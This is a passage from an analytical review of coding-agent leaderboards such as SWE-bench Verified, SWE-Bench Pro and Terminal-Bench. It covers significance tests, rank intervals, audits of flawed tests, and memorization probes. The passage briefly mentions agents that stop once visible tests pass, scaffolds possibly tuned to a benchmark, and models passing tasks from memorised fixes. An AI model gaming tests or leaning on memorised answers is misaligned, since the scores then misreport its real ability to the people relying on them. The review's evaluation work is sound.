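with $p$ capped at 1. A split of 31 to 30 gives $p = 1$, so it is no evidence at all. A split of 38 to 23 gives about 0.07, and 39 to 22 gives about 0.04. To pass the 5% threshold, the better system therefore has to win by 17 tasks, or 3.4 points.

A smaller lead can pass the test when two systems disagree on fewer tasks, but with one attempt per task, the lead must be at least six tasks. Six wins to none gives $p = 0.03$, while five to none gives 0.06. A six-task lead is 1.2 points on Verified, 0.8 on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro and 6.7 on Terminal-Bench. The test therefore could not separate the top three models in Vals AI's September 2026 results, whatever their task-by-task results, because they are only four tasks apart.

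### An audit of 254 submissions

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact McNemar test to the public SWE-bench leaderboards as they stood on 30 July 2026. It covers all 254 submissions with usable task-by-task results: 134 on Verified, 84 on Lite, 24 on the full benchmark and 12 on SWE-bench Multimodal, whose issues include images. The submissions date from 2023 to 2025, so they include no models from 2026.

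Two entries share first place on Verified, each solving 396 of 500 tasks. Both solve the same 378 and fail the same 86, and each solves a different 18 of the remaining 36. Six more entries are within 14 tasks of first place. The top ten entries all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail another 51, so their results differ on only 164 tasks, about a third of the benchmark.

The test separates none of the 29 pairs of neighbours in the top thirty. The median gap between neighbours is one task, and the median number of tasks on which they disagree is 61. The smallest $p$ among these pairs is 0.545, so a slightly looser threshold would not separate any of them either. The test also fails to separate any entries up to five places apart.

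| Split | Tasks | Entries compared | Spread of scores | Neighbouring pairs | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 30 | 8.8 points | 29 | 0 |
| Lite | 299 | 30 | 21.1 points | 29 | 0 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 18.3 points | 11 | 0 |
| Full SWE-bench | 2,294 | 24 | 52.4 points | 23 | 14 |

The result on the full benchmark shows that the test can detect differences when they are large enough. It doesn't show that 2,294 tasks would be enough to rank today's leaders, because the scores there are also much further apart. Adjacent entries differ by an average of 2.3 points on the full benchmark and 0.3 points in the top thirty of Verified.

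The top thirty entries span only 44 tasks, so neighbours would score nearly the same however good the benchmark was. The test's failure to separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs is therefore weaker evidence against the benchmark than it seems. Comparing all 435 possible pairs in the top thirty is fairer, and the test separates 194 of them, or 45%. If all thirty systems were equally good, chance would produce only about 22 such pairs. There are real differences within the top thirty, including the gap between 396 tasks and 352.

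With 435 tests, some allowance for false alarms is reasonable. Liu and colleagues use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest $p$ with 0.05/435, the next with 0.05/434 and so on, stopping at the first $p$ that exceeds its threshold. After the correction, 41 pairs remain significant. At the strictest threshold, two systems that disagree on 61 tasks would have to be 31 tasks apart, or 6.2 points, for the difference to be significant. Readers who scan the table for significant gaps need the correction, but those who chose two particular systems before looking at the results don't.

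The audit also reports KR-20, which measures how consistently a test's tasks rank the people or systems that take it. KR-20 is 0.994 across all 134 entries on Verified but 0.475 across the top ten. The audit cites a conventional minimum of about 0.90 for decisions about individuals. KR-20 tends to drop whenever the members of a group become more alike, so the lower value doesn't mean the tasks got worse. They still distinguish a 2023 system from a 2025 one very well.

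### Why removing the easy tasks adds no evidence

Two systems with equal scores could be good at different things. Liu and colleagues check this by taking the tasks that the lower-scoring system in a pair solves and calculating the share that the higher-scoring one also solves, which they call nesting. The two tied leaders each solve 396 tasks and have 378 of them in common, so their nesting is 95%. If one of them had solved its 396 tasks at random, the expected nesting would be 79%. Across the 16 entries that solve at least 370 tasks, median nesting is 93.5%, compared with 77.4% expected from the scores alone.

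The leading systems therefore succeed mostly on the same tasks. One likely reason is that many of them contain the same model. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) found that most high-scoring entries on Lite and Verified relied on proprietary models, particularly Claude 4. Another is that some tasks are simply easier. Human reviewers had estimated that 49% of the 285 tasks solved by all of the top ten would take less than 15 minutes, compared with 14% of the 51 that none of them solved. (Some of those 51 may have faulty tests.)

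The benchmark's leaders are hard to separate because the tasks that only one of two systems solves are split almost evenly between them. Liu and colleagues blame nesting, but this doesn't quite follow, because overlap makes a paired test more sensitive. If a system solved everything its rival solved and six more tasks, nesting would be complete and the McNemar test would separate the two.

They also describe the gain from combining systems as small. The top ten together solve 449 tasks, 53 more than the best one alone. That gain is larger than the 44-task gap between first and thirtieth place. Part of it is surely luck, since ten attempts by one system would also solve more tasks than one attempt.

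To sharpen the ranking, the audit deleted the 291 tasks that the top twenty systems either all solved or all failed, leaving 209. The spread of the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points and three pairs of neighbours changed places, but the test still did not separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs.

In the example of 61 disagreements split 39 to 22, the better system leads by 17 tasks, which is 3.4 percentage points on 500 tasks and 8.1 on 209. If the two systems agree on all the deleted tasks, the split is still 39 to 22 and $p$ is still 0.04. Deleting the tasks makes the benchmark cheaper to run, but it also makes every lead look more than twice as large without adding evidence that any of them is real.

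Adding tasks does provide new evidence, but it may take a great many. If one system wins $b$ of the disagreements and the other wins $c$, and both numbers grow in proportion to the size of the benchmark, then the benchmark has to grow by a factor of about

$$k = 1.96^2\,\frac{b+c}{(b-c)^2}$$

before the difference becomes significant. For a split of 28 to 26, this is 52, which means about 26,000 tasks like the present ones. If one system won 60% of the disagreements instead, about 900 tasks would be enough.

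Liu and colleagues therefore recommend judging new tasks by whether they produce lopsided disagreements. Looking for harder tasks in general may well reveal real differences between systems, but keeping a task because a particular system wins it builds the result into the benchmark.

### One model in many scaffolds

Many teams on the SWE-bench leaderboards used the same models, so the public records can also be used to compare scaffolds. On Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears in nine scaffolds and solves between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 points. The range is 19.8 points for Claude 4 Sonnet across eight scaffolds and 15.6 points for GPT-4o across six. All three ranges are larger than the 8.8-point spread of the top thirty.

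These differences are also far larger than the average gap between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent in Liu and Han's controlled experiment. In the public records, each team chose its scaffold and model together and decided how much work to put in and when to submit. The program behind a scaffold's name can also change. Three submissions that combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the scaffold of the software company EPAM solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The 29.8 points are therefore a fair measure of how much entries with the same model have differed, but a poor estimate of what someone would gain by switching scaffolds today.

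In more recent tests under a single protocol, the scaffold's effect on scores depended on the model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) introduces a revised, 642-task version of SWE-Bench Pro and tests three models on it in three scaffolds each. GLM-5.3's scores varied by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7, and Inkling's by 7.5 (from 84.1% to 91.6%). Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.3 in two of the scaffolds and lost to it by 0.6 points in the third. That difference is about four tasks, too few for the reversal to be statistically significant under McNemar's test.

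The audit found much larger reversals. The EPAM and Agentless scaffolds swap order between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the gap between them changes by 75.5 tasks. To check whether luck could explain such changes, Liu and colleagues drew 500 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculated the change, repeating this 100,000 times. They could test nine combinations of two scaffolds and two models, and six showed significant changes after Holm's correction. Not all six are reversals, since EPAM's scaffold beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

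If the benefit of a scaffold depends on the model, subtracting a fixed number of points for each scaffold won't recover a ranking of the models. Some evidence suggests that such a correction would still work reasonably well on average. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) adds a part for the model and a part for the scaffold to estimate each agent's ability, then uses that estimate to predict which tasks the agent will solve. On Verified its predictions scored 0.939, close to the 0.945 of a reference version that was given the answers. On SWE-Bench Pro the gap was wider, 0.870 against 0.919. Predictions can be good across thousands of results and still miss a few strong exceptions, which matter to anyone choosing between two particular systems.

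The audit's own version of this sum explains 98.9% of the variation in its scores, but that means very little because it was fitted using 16 adjustable numbers for 20 average scores.

The records limit this kind of analysis. Only 61 of the 134 Verified submissions have a single usable model label, so the comparison of scaffolds leaves out more than half of the leaderboard. Even the usable labels are inconsistent, with the same model appearing as both "claude-sonnet-4" and "claude-4-sonnet".

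### Tiers and rank intervals

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the thirty ranks with a few tiers. They go down the list from the top and start a new tier whenever the McNemar test finds a significant difference between an entry and the current tier's leader. This gives three tiers: eight entries that solved 382 to 396 tasks, twelve that solved 362 to 378, and ten that solved 352 to 359. With Holm's correction there are only two tiers, of 19 and 11 entries.

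The tiers show roughly how coarse the evidence is, but their edges are somewhat arbitrary. An entry that solved 382 tasks is in the top tier and one that solved 378 is in the next, although a lead of four tasks can never pass the test. The lower entry is in a different tier because it differs significantly from the leader, not from the entry just above it.

A rank interval avoids these edges by giving each system its own range of plausible ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build it from paired tests against every other system, with Holm's correction. With $M$ systems and rank 1 as the best,

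$$\text{best possible rank} = 1 + \#\{\text{systems significantly better}\},$$
$$\text{worst possible rank} = M - \#\{\text{systems significantly worse}\}.$$

If paired tests show that ten systems in a table of thirty are significantly worse than a given entry and none is significantly better, that entry's rank is somewhere from 1 to 20. A more common method resamples the data many times and records how the ranks vary. In simulations with tied systems, the resampling intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the intervals built from paired tests. Neuhof and Benjamini also applied their paired-test method to 45 models from Arena's chat data. For about half of the models, it gave the same range of ranks that Arena publishes, and for the others it gave a wider one.

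Ordinary rank intervals are valid for a single look at the results. People tend to check a leaderboard repeatedly while an evaluation is still running and stop once the order seems clear, and each check is another chance to see a convincing lead that is due to luck. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked the results 200 times. Ordinary rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the simulations, depending on the test.

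Their alternative imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction of it, task after task, that one system will outscore the other. If that system isn't really better, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever having 20 times the original stake is at most 5%. Reaching that amount is therefore good evidence that the system is better, whenever it happens. The method combines such bets over all pairs and possible orders, and it produced a false statement in 1.6% of the simulations. It requires a fixed list of models, so it doesn't yet suit a leaderboard that keeps adding new ones.

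### How large a lead has to be

A lead that only just passes a significance test may not pass again on a fresh set of tasks. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, asks for more. A benchmark "resolves" a gap if it has enough tasks to detect a true difference of that size 80% of the time. With $\sigma_D$ for the standard deviation of the task-by-task difference and $\delta$ for the gap, the required number of tasks is

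$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

In practice, the lead has to be 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. For two systems that disagree on 61 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, that is a lead of 22 tasks, or 4.4 percentage points.

Kotawala applied this to 40 comparisons among five small open-weight models on four general tests of reasoning and knowledge. The tests resolved none of the seven gaps of up to 2 points, six of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points, and all 23 gaps above 5 points. Because the models had answered the same questions, comparing them question by question reduced the number of questions required by a median factor of 2.15.

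Wide score gaps are also reliable in Khosravi and Huo's data on 395 models. After half of MMLU's questions, their method had confirmed 50% of the final pairwise orderings among the twenty highest scorers and 91% among twenty models spread across the whole leaderboard.

Even a very large benchmark doesn't settle every close ranking. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has 12,032 questions, over twenty times the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Kotawala found that it could statistically distinguish the two models in five of the nine adjacent pairs in its top ten.

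### The mix of tasks

All of these calculations treat benchmark tasks as independent, but the tasks come in groups. On MMLU-Pro, much of the 6.6-point gap between the fourth- and fifth-place models comes from a few subjects. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to resolve that gap, but when Kotawala allowed for differences between subjects, the number needed rose to 13,621, more than the benchmark has. With this adjustment, MMLU-Pro resolves only three of the nine gaps.

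*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compares 15 models on MMLU. When every answer counts as a separate observation, each model gets its own rank. When each of the 57 subjects counts as one observation, the models' ranges of possible ranks overlap, and three different models could be in fourth place. The right unit depends on whether the reader wants to know how the models rank on these particular questions, which calls for counting answers, or how they would rank on new subjects, which calls for counting subjects.

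The groups in SWE-bench are software projects, and Django is the largest. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reanalyzed the same 134 Verified submissions and gave each of the 12 projects equal weight. Scores moved by up to 12 points. Live-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5, one of the two tied leaders, fell from 79.2% to 76.8%. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, which had been two tasks behind, took first place with 78.0%.

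The new order is no more certain than the old one. The confidence intervals for those two scores are each about 15 points wide, partly because a project with few tasks now counts as much as Django. Equal weights aren't more correct than the original mix, which someone who works on Django might reasonably prefer. Huang then compared the 45 pairs in the top ten, ranking one system above another only if it led by at least 2 points and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Five pairs met both conditions, 39 were too close to call, and the result for one depended on the weighting. Once adjusted for the 45 comparisons, none of the intervals excluded zero.

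### Why "not separable" does not mean equal

Systems in the same tier may still differ in ability. The two leaders on Verified have identical scores but different results on 36 tasks, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{36}$, or 6 tasks, and the 95% interval extends about 2.4 points either way. One system could really be two points better than the other, and this benchmark would often fail to show it. To establish that two systems are practically equal, an analyst would have to set the largest difference that doesn't matter and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. Liu and colleagues set no such limit and say that their tiers don't establish equality.

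Repeated runs might separate some of these pairs. Each submission in the audit is a single run, so some of the 61 disagreements between typical neighbours are probably chance variation that would average out. Wang compares two models that started from the same checkpoint and were then trained differently. With one answer per task on Verified, the difference between them was 1.7 standard errors, which isn't significant. Averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Models this similar are a favourable case, because almost exactly the same tasks are hard for both.

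For someone who has to choose between two systems and knows only their scores, the one with the higher score is still the better choice. If their results differ on 61 tasks and one leads by 11, the difference isn't significant ($p$ is about 0.2), but the leader has a roughly 92% probability of being the better system, assuming neither was favoured beforehand. With a lead of one task, the probability is about 55%, and a small difference in price would be a better reason to choose.

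## Expert audits of the tasks and their tests

Statistical tests on published results assume that every pass and fail was graded correctly. Someone has to read the task, the hidden tests and the patch to check the grading.

### Two grading errors

A false rejection occurs when a correct patch fails the hidden tests. One of OpenAI's examples comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user reported that pylint's diagram generator ignored type hints, and the maintainers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import this function, but the task description doesn't mention it, so a patch that repairs the diagrams without it fails with an import error before any test can run.

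The other example comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. One pull request fixed three separate problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, and its tests cover all three. The task description mentions only one, that the function overlooks zero as a root. OpenAI saw models fix that problem but fail the tests for the other two.

The pylint and SymPy tests both reject correct patches. OpenAI at first called the pylint tests too narrow and the SymPy tests too wide, but has since given the two categories clearer names, "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts".

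*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a false acceptance, in which a wrong patch passes the tests, from the plotting library seaborn. The patch was supposed to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values, and the project's own test has missing values in both x and y. An IBM agent wrote a patch that removes missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if their lengths differ. It passes the test but crashes when only x has a missing value.

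### What grading errors do to a ranking

Suppose a system writes a correct patch for a share $q$ of the tasks. The tests reject a share $r$ of its correct patches and accept a share $a$ of its wrong ones. Its score is then

$$S = q(1-r) + (1-q)a.$$

If $r$ and $a$ are the same for systems A and B, subtracting one score from the other gives

$$S_A - S_B = (1-r-a)(q_A - q_B).$$

The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same as long as correct patches are more likely to pass than wrong ones. If these pass rates differ between the systems, the order can change. The numbers in this table are made up to illustrate both cases.

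| Grading errors | A, correct on 70% | B, correct on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% |
| Tests reject 20% of correct patches and accept 10% of wrong ones | 59% | 52% |
| As above, but tests reject only 5% of B's correct patches | 59% | 61% |
| As in the second row, but tests accept 30% of B's wrong patches | 59% | 60% |

Flawed tests may affect some systems more than others. A model that has memorized the original fix will tend to use the function names that the tests require, so overly strict tests will reject fewer of its correct patches. A model that stops working as soon as the visible tests pass may get more wrong patches accepted. A count of flawed tasks is therefore of little use in judging the ranking until someone checks which systems gained or lost from the flaws.

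### OpenAI's audit of Verified

For an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on SWE-bench Verified and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Of the 138, 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests that checked behavior the task did not describe, and 5.1% had other problems.

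The 59.4% is a share of the 138 hard tasks that OpenAI reviewed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. The audit doesn't support applying the percentage to the whole benchmark, because unfair tests make tasks hard to pass and OpenAI reviewed only tasks that were hard to pass. Reviewing only hard tasks also made false acceptances difficult to find. A test that accepts wrong patches makes a task easier, so most such tests would be among the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not review.

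OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Later scores suggest that "impossible" was too strong for most of them. In September 2026, Vals AI published a top score of 97.0%, which means the leading model failed only 15 tasks. If Vals AI used the original tasks and tests, that model passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have guessed the unstated requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the original fixes. OpenAI suspected memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. It gave the flawed tasks and its own probes for memorized patches as its two reasons for no longer reporting Verified scores, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

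### OpenAI's audit of Pro

That recommendation lasted five months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents with access to each codebase repeatedly ran tests and investigated failures, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers judged each task, forming an opinion before they looked at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

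The percentages are shares of all 731 tasks, so they describe the benchmark much better than the 59.4% describes Verified. They could still be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

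By the engineers' figures, about 180 tasks have faults that can make a correct patch fail. The best score on Pro had reached 80.3% by then, so the top model failed about 144 tasks and must have passed at least 36 of the faulty ones. As on Verified, a faulty task can be unfair but still possible to pass, and some models may be better than others at guessing what its tests require.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation of Pro and called for new, purpose-built benchmarks written by experienced developers. OpenAI has a stake in the matter, since its GPT-5.5 had trailed Claude Opus 4.7 on Pro by almost six points in April. But a critic with different interests had already reported similar problems.

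Neither audit re-ranked the models without the flawed tasks. Nobody else can do so from OpenAI's work because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its findings without labels for individual tasks.

### Datacurve's check of the grader

The earlier critic was Datacurve, which was launching DeepSWE as a rival to Pro in May 2026. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task, about 900 trials per benchmark. An AI judge decided whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reported that Pro's tests "accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time" and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

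The 8.5% and 24% figures must be shares of all trials, although that wording suggests they are the shares of wrong patches that passed and of correct patches that failed. If they were, the overall share of wrong verdicts would lie between 8.5% and 24%. VentureBeat gives it as 32%, about the sum of the two figures.

This makes the grader look considerably worse. If, for illustration, Pro's tests passed half of the trials, then 41.5% of all trials would be correct and passed, and another 24% would be correct but failed. The tests would have rejected 24 of every 65.5 correct patches (37%) and accepted 8.5 of every 34.5 wrong ones (25%). If those rates were the same for every model, a true gap of ten points would shrink to about four by the formula above. This fits Datacurve's observation that model scores span 30 points on Pro and 70 on DeepSWE, though DeepSWE's longer tasks could also explain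 the wider spread.

The figures are much less precise than they would be with 900 independent trials. One badly written test can affect all 30 attempts at its task, so in the worst case the sample is effectively 30 tasks, and the 24% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Datacurve also relied on an AI judge and had an interest in showing that Pro's grader was worse than its own, though it published its tasks and run records so others can check the judgments. The engineers in OpenAI's later audit found faults that can reject correct patches in about 25% of Pro's tasks. The close match with Datacurve's 24% is partly luck, because Datacurve measured a share of trials rather than tasks, but both figures are evidence of a large problem with false rejections.

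### Adding tests and ranking again

Researchers have added tests to SWE-bench and regraded old patches to see how grading errors affect the leaderboard. In the UTBoost study, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests. Whenever a submitted patch and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were inadequate. They found inadequate tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

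They also found that SWE-bench's grader, which reads the names of passing tests from a log, misread names that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Fixing the grader changed the lists of required tests for more than half the tasks in each split, but revealed only 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified that had passed and should have failed.

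Together, the new tests and the repaired program overturned 176 passes on Lite and 169 on Verified. By the researchers' count, 18 of 44 ranks changed on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. Amazon's agent had led devlo's by 55.0% to 54.2% at the top of Verified, but it lost seven passes and devlo's lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

Most of these changes were small. In the published tables, no system moved more than three places on Lite or two on Verified, and several of those that moved on Verified had originally been tied. Amazon's original lead was four tasks, which is too few to be statistically significant in a paired test.

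A later and more aggressive project, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), added tests for parts of the code that the original tests never ran. It also generated believable but wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in Verified and rejected 19.78% of the top 30 agents' previously passing patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

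Most of the leader's 16.6-point drop did not affect its rank, because the other agents lost a lot too. The leader had solved 394 tasks and kept 311 of them. If it had lost the average share, it would have kept about 316. Losing about five more tasks than average helped push it down four places because so many agents had nearly the same score.

### Different from the reference patch, or wrong?

Extra tests can create a new problem because the people who write them usually take the reference patch as the standard, and a correct patch can differ from it. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) measured how often this makes the verdict unclear, using three agents' passing patches on SWE-bench Verified.

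The researchers first ran each project's full set of existing tests on the passing patches. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss damage elsewhere. Depending on the agent, between 7.2% and 8.4% of the passing patches failed the full tests. The researchers then used their own tool, PatchDiff, which has an AI model write tests to expose differences in behavior between a submitted patch and the reference patch. It found differences for 29.6% of the passing patches, and the researchers call these patches suspicious.

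| Agent | Official score | After running all project tests | Counting suspicious patches as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

No ranks changed in either case, though LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands shrank from 7.2 points to 2.2 in the last column. That column lowers the scores too much. The researchers inspected 77 suspicious patches by hand and found 22 certainly wrong and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often because the issue didn't say what the software should do in the case the test exposed. If the 77 were typical, around 11% of passing patches were certainly wrong, and the official scores were a little over six points too high.

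SWE-ABS also takes the expected results for its tests from the reference patch, so it may have rejected some correct patches that made a different choice about something the issue left open, such as the wording of an error message. New grading errors could therefore partly explain the fall to fifth place.

### Removing flawed tasks

An alternative is to drop the unfair tasks and recalculate the scores. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built an AI auditor from Claude Opus 4.7 and applied it to 168 benchmarks. For each task, it reads the instructions, the tests and the reference solution, and in one mode it also reads the records of agents' attempts. One of its instructions is to consider whether most of five competent developers who saw only the prompt would write solutions that fail the tests. It marks a flaw as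 major if no amount of expertise could make up for the missing information, and as minor if a good developer could work out what to do.

The auditor found OpenAI's pylint and SymPy examples without searching the web. When people checked 25 of its major findings on Verified, they fully agreed with 92%. Elsewhere, they fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks.

Removing the tasks with major flaws raised the leading Verified scores by 4 to 5 points. The top four systems stayed in place, but ten of the top fifteen moved, most by one or two places. Also removing the tasks with minor flaws raised scores by 11 to 13 points. The top three stayed in place, but all twelve systems below them moved, by up to eight places.

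Fourth and fifteenth place on the cleaned list are only 0.8 points apart, so a small difference in score can move an agent many places. One agent rose eight places when its score went from 74.8% to 88.0%, while another fell eight when its score went from 76.8% to 87.5%. The second agent's original two-point lead was weak evidence that it was better, and the first agent's new half-point lead is even weaker evidence that the first is better.

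The changes on Terminal-Bench 2 are harder to dismiss. With all flagged tasks removed, Codex with GPT-5.5 kept first place, but the other 14 systems in the top 15 moved by up to seven places. The scores rose by very different amounts.

| Agent and model | Original score | Without flagged tasks | Gain | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeCode, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 88.2% | 6.4 | down 3 |
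| ForgeCode, GPT-5.4 | 81.8% | 87.5% | 5.7 | down 4 |
| ForgeCode, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.4% | 85.9% | 7.5 | down 7 |
| Droid, GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.3% | 89.5% | 12.2 | up 5 |
| Terminus-KIRA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 88.4% | 13.6 | up 7 |

All three ForgeCode entries gained relatively little, even though their models come from three different companies. They must have passed the flagged tasks more often than most of their rivals did, most likely because of their shared scaffold. The scaffold may be better at working out unstated requirements, which is a useful skill, or its makers may have tuned it to this benchmark. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Either way, the result matches the made-up example, where the tests reject fewer of one system's correct patches and this changes the ranking.

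Scores calculated after flawed tasks are removed should be read with caution for two reasons. Tasks with minor flaws are solvable by definition, so removing them also removes some legitimate difficulty. And an auditor that sees agents fail a task may be quicker to call it flawed, which would raise scores automatically because failed tasks would be removed. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the agent had passed many of the flagged tasks, so failure alone doesn't explain the flags.

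Removing tasks also leaves false acceptances on the remaining tasks untouched, so this method raises scores, while adding tests lowers them. The leader in the SWE-ABS study had the same 78.8% score as ByteDance's TRAE agent with the Doubao model, and is probably the same entry. It scores 62.2% and ranks fifth with stronger tests, but scores 90.3% and ranks third with every flagged task removed, a difference of 28 points and two places.

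### Writing new tests for each patch

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, is designed to avoid penalizing patches for harmless differences. GPT-5.5 compares each passing patch with the task's written requirements and writes tests for anything that seems to be missing. A new test counts only if the reference patch passes it. A second AI agent, which may not use the reference patch to decide what the task requires, then checks that the test requires only what the prompt demands.

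Of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, 1,545 failed at least one such test, or 34.4%.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts that failed a new test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

These totals combine all the models tested on each benchmark, so they don't show how much the rankings changed. On Verified and Pro, the rankings couldn't change because the researchers tested only one model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

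The method treats the benchmarks differently, so the table's apparent ranking, with Verified's tests best and DeepSWE's worst, may be misleading. When a requirement is only implied, TestJack counts a violation against the patch only if at least half of the models met the requirement. Otherwise, it attributes the violation to the prompt. With a single model, this excuses any implied requirement that the model always misses. On DeepSWE, which had several models, the same omission could count as a failure if the other models met the requirement. DeepSWE's reference solutions are also over five times as long as Pro's, which leaves more requirements to violate.

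Even so, the result for DeepSWE is hard to reconcile with Datacurve's. Datacurve found that DeepSWE's tests wrongly accepted 0.3% of all trials, while Yao and colleagues found 1,240 of 6,236, or about 20%. Both used AI judges, so they disagree largely about how complete a patch has to be. One patch that failed in the TestJack study was clearly wrong. It cut off the end of a compressed file, which made the file unreadable, but it passed the official test because that test only compared file sizes. Another patch handled reversed lists properly except when a program assigned a list to its own reversal, a mistake that many human reviewers would also miss. The 34.4% includes both sorts of failure, and human engineers would have to judge how many are serious.

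The re-rankings on Verified mostly reordered systems whose scores were already too close to tell apart. On Terminal-Bench, some re-rankings also moved systems that were further apart, because flawed tasks had favored particular entries. None of these studies has published a new ranking for DeepSWE or Pro, where the audits found the highest error rates.

### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Wherever a score appears, it would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks of the solutions, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would give a second score for that part. Companies would have to do the same for their internal benchmarks.

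The second score is the most useful item for judging rankings because it shows whether the order depends on the flawed tasks. Developers could choose to report only the better of the two scores, so a leaderboard would have to show both for every entry. Publishing the unstated details could put them in the training data of future models, but adding them to the task description would at least give every system the same information.

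Published figures give a rough idea of the cost.

| Audit | Amount of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI auditor, reading task files only | 500 Verified tasks | about $210 |
| UTBoost's extra tests | 500 Verified tasks | about $800, plus server time and manual review |
| TestJack, sampling some patches | 2,931 passing attempts | about $4,000 |
| TestJack, examining every patch | the same 2,931 attempts | about $26,000 |
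| OpenAI's engineers on Pro | 286 tasks, five reviews each | 1,430 reviews |

OpenAI didn't say what its engineers cost. If each review took an hour at $100, the total would be $143,000. Cheap automated audits can't fully replace this work, because about a quarter of the AI auditor's major findings across benchmarks did not get full agreement from human reviewers. But the audits can reduce the work by flagging which tasks people should read, as OpenAI's filter did.

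Benchmark makers need to pay for a review of the tasks only once per version. They have to keep paying to check for false acceptances, because each new system can produce wrong patches that pass in new ways. TestJack's cheaper version reuses tests from one patch on others, but the full audit confirmed only about half of the failures it reported, so it is not yet a reliable substitute.

OpenAI already has engineers' judgments on 138 tasks from Verified and 286 from Pro, and task-by-task results for many systems are public. If OpenAI released those judgments, anyone could remove the flawed tasks and recalculate the rankings at almost no cost.

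## Memory tests and results on new tasks

A model that remembers the original fix can pass a test, fair or unfair, without solving the problem. SWE-bench's tasks and solutions have been public since 2023, so current models were probably trained on many of them. This distorts the ranking only if some models gained more from it than others.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models could not see the code or a list of files. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On issues from seven popular Python projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy and pandas, the highest accuracy was 53% according to the paper's text, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56%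 for Claude Opus 4.

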